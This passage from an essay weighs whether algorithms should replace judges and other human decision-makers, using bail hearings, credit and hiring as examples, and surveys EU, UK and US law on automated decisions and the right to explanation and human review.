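This overstates how mechanical the magistrates were, because the researchers had removed the roughly 18% of cases that none of their good models could predict. They read the paperwork for 100 of these and traced them all to errors on the forms, records from other places or details missing from the data. One defendant had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere, and the magistrate granted him a personal bond. In two family assault cases that looked alike in the data, one defendant got a personal bond and the other did not, because the second assault was more violent.

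Individual facts seem to change the result in a minority of cases. Every defendant should have a chance to raise such facts, but that doesn't require a judge to decide every case. Suppose the judges have 500 minutes for 100 defendants. If the algorithm releases the 60 safest immediately, the judges can spend 12.5 minutes on each of the other 40 instead of 5. The 60 have little reason to object, although a victim might have wanted a say. Harris County already does something similar without an algorithm. Under a 2019 court settlement, people arrested for most misdemeanours are released automatically, and magistrates hold hearings on the more serious ones.

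Many people want more than this. In the survey by Bosri and colleagues, participants preferred human decisions to automated ones in three of the four settings, and they valued people's ability to consider things missing from the data. But the participants may have been imagining a better hearing than this man would get.

### A decision open to challenge

BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people can't challenge an unfair or mistaken decision if they don't know why a company made it. The same is true when a judge gives no reasons for a decision.

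If the man wants to dispute a fact, a published points table is more useful to him than the video hearing. He can show that a missed hearing on his record belongs to someone else, and his new score follows automatically. If a judge gives no reasons, he can only try another judge, and the outcome may depend on which one he gets. In Harris County, rulings on two similar cases matched about 76% of the time when the same magistrate heard both, and about 55% when different magistrates did. Manchanda and colleagues call the 55% figure close to random guessing, though the level expected by chance depends on how often each magistrate grants personal bonds, and cases with similar records can still differ in real ways.

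The algorithm does worse if the man objects that it leaves something out. He will get the same answer however often he appeals to the same table. Someone has to listen to his account of being in hospital, decide whether it is true and have the power to change the result.

A person can review the decision after the algorithm has made it, as long as the delay does little harm. A borrower can wait a week for a loan officer to check her record. A defendant who spent that week in jail could lose his job, so he needs a review before the court detains him or within hours afterward.

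### Reasons made up afterwards

People sometimes invent the reasons they give for their decisions, which weakens the argument that the man can at least ask a judge to explain. *Principles for the Application of Human Intelligence*, a satirical reply to this kind of argument published in Behavioral Scientist, applies the usual tests for algorithms to people. It describes a patient whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of the brain. The psychologist Michael Gazzaniga showed a chicken claw to the half that controls speech and a snowy scene to the other half. The patient pointed to a chicken with one hand and a shovel with the other. When Gazzaniga asked about the shovel, the patient explained that you need one to clean out the chicken shed. In another experiment, people hypnotised to feel disgust at arbitrary words later invented absurd reasons for the resulting judgments.

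The evidence from split-brain patients and hypnotised people shows that people can sincerely give a false reason, which makes it harder to claim that human explanations are more truthful than a computer's. These people are unusual, so the evidence can't show how often judges do this. Even the account of the 100 Harris County cases relies partly on reasons the magistrates wrote down themselves.

But a reason can be useful even if it isn't what moved the judge. If a judge writes that she jailed a man because of a pending charge, his lawyer can show that prosecutors have dropped the charge, or ask why she released someone else with the same one. She has publicly committed to a reason that others can test. A court that uses an interpretable model can do the same, and the reason it gives will be the one that determined the score. The judge in the five-minute hearing gives no reason, so this defence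 of human judgment doesn't apply to that man's case.

### Someone to answer for the decision

The people who choose the outcome an algorithm predicts and the threshold for acting on it can answer for those choices, although nobody can sack the algorithm itself or vote it out of office. It may be harder to hold anyone responsible for the combined effect of many judges' decisions. In Harris County, models fitted to the decisions of two magistrates predicted opposite rulings in 94% of cases with defendants aged 24 or younger. No official chose that difference, so none has to defend it. If the county used a single published rule, someone would have to decide how it treats young defendants.

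A court can also blame its software company for an automated decision while the company blames the court's settings, leaving nobody responsible. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant is suing a company whose software employers use to screen candidates. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Ali on the Right to a Fair Algorithm* (2026), a 2026 ruling narrowed access to the company's bias-testing data. A court that automates decisions should therefore name an official responsible for the results and insist on a contract that lets it publish the tests.

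Some people will still feel that the state shouldn't jail anyone unless a human is willing to make that decision personally. Better predictions can't resolve this objection. It is much stronger for jail than for a loan, but it is somewhat weaker if the person who decides barely looks at the case.

### Judging people by what others did

The man's score of 4 describes how other people with the same score behaved. Most people in New Mexico with that score came to court, so a court that jailed everyone with it would mostly jail people who would have turned up.

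Judges also rely on other people's behaviour. A judge who expects a 20-year-old to miss court has learned this from other 20-year-olds. Age was an important variable for all 21 Harris County magistrates.

The objection is stronger against using particular facts than against algorithms in general. Missing a hearing is something the man did, even though other people's records determine how many points it adds, whereas his age and neighbourhood are not things he did. A court could decide to ignore age and neighbourhood and accept less accurate predictions. That would be easier to enforce with a points table than with a judge who can see him.

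Someone could go further and argue that nobody should be jailed for something they haven't yet done, however accurate the prediction. That would mean rejecting premise 1 for bail, and it would rule out relying on the judge's predictions as well as the algorithm's.

For this court, then, the arguments allow automatic release but count against automatic jailing without a prompt hearing. They also don't show that the existing video hearing is good enough.

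### The law in the European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A separate directive has a similar rule for the police and criminal courts.

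In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The court rejected the argument that the agency only produces a score and the bank makes the decision. A company therefore can't avoid Article 22 simply by buying its scores from someone else.

The research programme AlgoSoc contrasts the AI Act's explicit right to an explanation with the ambiguity of the GDPR. The EU Court of Justice removed much of that ambiguity in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), where a phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how the check had actually used their data. Providing a mathematical formula would not meet that requirement, but explaining how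 different data would have changed the result might. If the company claims that the details are a trade secret, a regulator or court must see them and weigh the company's interests against the customer's.

The AI Act adds rules for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring and credit scoring. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26 requires organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Laux and Ruschemeier explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that providers must also help those people to be aware of automation bias. These rules don't require a person to make each decision.

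These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set them to start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A lender could therefore keep using an old system for years without meeting the new rules.

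The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22, it covers decisions that a person makes using the system's output. The 2026 regulation did not postpone this article, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the Act's general start date remained August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so the right probably has little practical effect before then.

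Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI to predict from profiling or personality traits alone whether a person will commit a crime. AI may still support a human assessment that is based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The Act's non-binding preamble also states that AI should not replace judges.

### The law in the United Kingdom

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rules, in force since February 2026, organisations can automate significant decisions on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

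The change probably matters more to employers than to lenders, which could often already rely on the contract exception. An employer would have found it hard to show that rejecting applicants automatically was necessary for a contract. The Act treats a decision as automated if no person was meaningfully involved, so the safeguards still apply if someone merely signs off on it.

### The law in the United States

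American law has no general right to a human decision. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin case about COMPAS, the defendant argued that he couldn't check the secret formula and that a score based on groups denied him an individual sentence. The court replied that he could check much of the information behind the score, and that the judge had considered other factors. But it prohibited judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The ruling, which binds only Wisconsin's courts, also requires a written warning that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals.

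Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. In the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024), agencies of the previous administration said that using complex technology was no defence for breaking this rule. The woman who scored 56 when she needed 60 would learn that her late payment counted against her. If the late payment was recorded in error, correcting the record would raise her score to 71, but she would have no general federal right to have a person reconsider the refusal.

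The same statement warned that hiring software could have a disparate impact. The current administration opposes liability for disparate impact. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to give low priority to enforcing it, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed this liability from its rules for organisations that receive federal funds. But Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal a statute. Workers can still sue, as the Workday case shows, though they now get much less help from federal agencies.

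State laws differ. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, while a Texas law that took effect the same month applies only where there is intent to discriminate. From January 2027, businesses must follow California's rules on automated decisions, which cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The rules give people notice, an explanation on request and, with exceptions, a right to opt out or appeal to a person.

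Colorado repealed its 2024 AI Act before it took effect. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a federal court blocked the act's enforcement in April 2026 and the governor signed a narrower replacement in May. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, though ordinary discrimination law still applies. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

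Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers areas such as lending, jobs, housing and education, but not bail. If software materially influences a refusal, the company has 30 days to describe the software's role in plain language. The applicant has a right to have incorrect data corrected, but not a score or prediction. They can also ask for review by a trained person who has authority to change the decision, considers the primary evidence and "does not default to the system output".

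That definition of human review is demanding enough that it would exclude a routine signature. But companies have to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A lender that makes thousands of small loans might argue that it can't afford to look again at every refusal. Applicants can't sue under the new law, because only the attorney general can enforce it.

### What each rule does to replacement

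| Rule | Premise it protects | Effect on replacement |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | 6 | Forbids it unless an exception applies, then sets conditions |
| GDPR right to information (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*) | 6 | Only requires reasons |
| AI Act, crime prediction from profiling alone | 6 | Forbids it |
| AI Act, human oversight (from December 2027) | 4 and 6 | Sets conditions |
| AI Act, Article 86 | 6 | Only requires reasons |
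| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | 6 | Sets conditions, with tighter limits for sensitive data |
| *State v. Loomis* | 1 and 6 | Forbids it in Wisconsin sentencing |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act, refusal notices | 6 | Only requires reasons |
| US disparate impact law and the Illinois statute | 5 | Sets conditions |
| Texas statute | 5, for intentional discrimination | Sets conditions |
| California regulations (from January 2027) | 6 | Sets conditions |
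| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 (from January 2027) | 6 | Sets conditions |

None of these rules requires an organisation to show premise 3, that its algorithm predicts better than the people it replaces. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, but it doesn't make human performance the standard. A lender could therefore replace skilled loan officers with a less accurate model and still comply if it gave reasons, offered reviews and did not discriminate.
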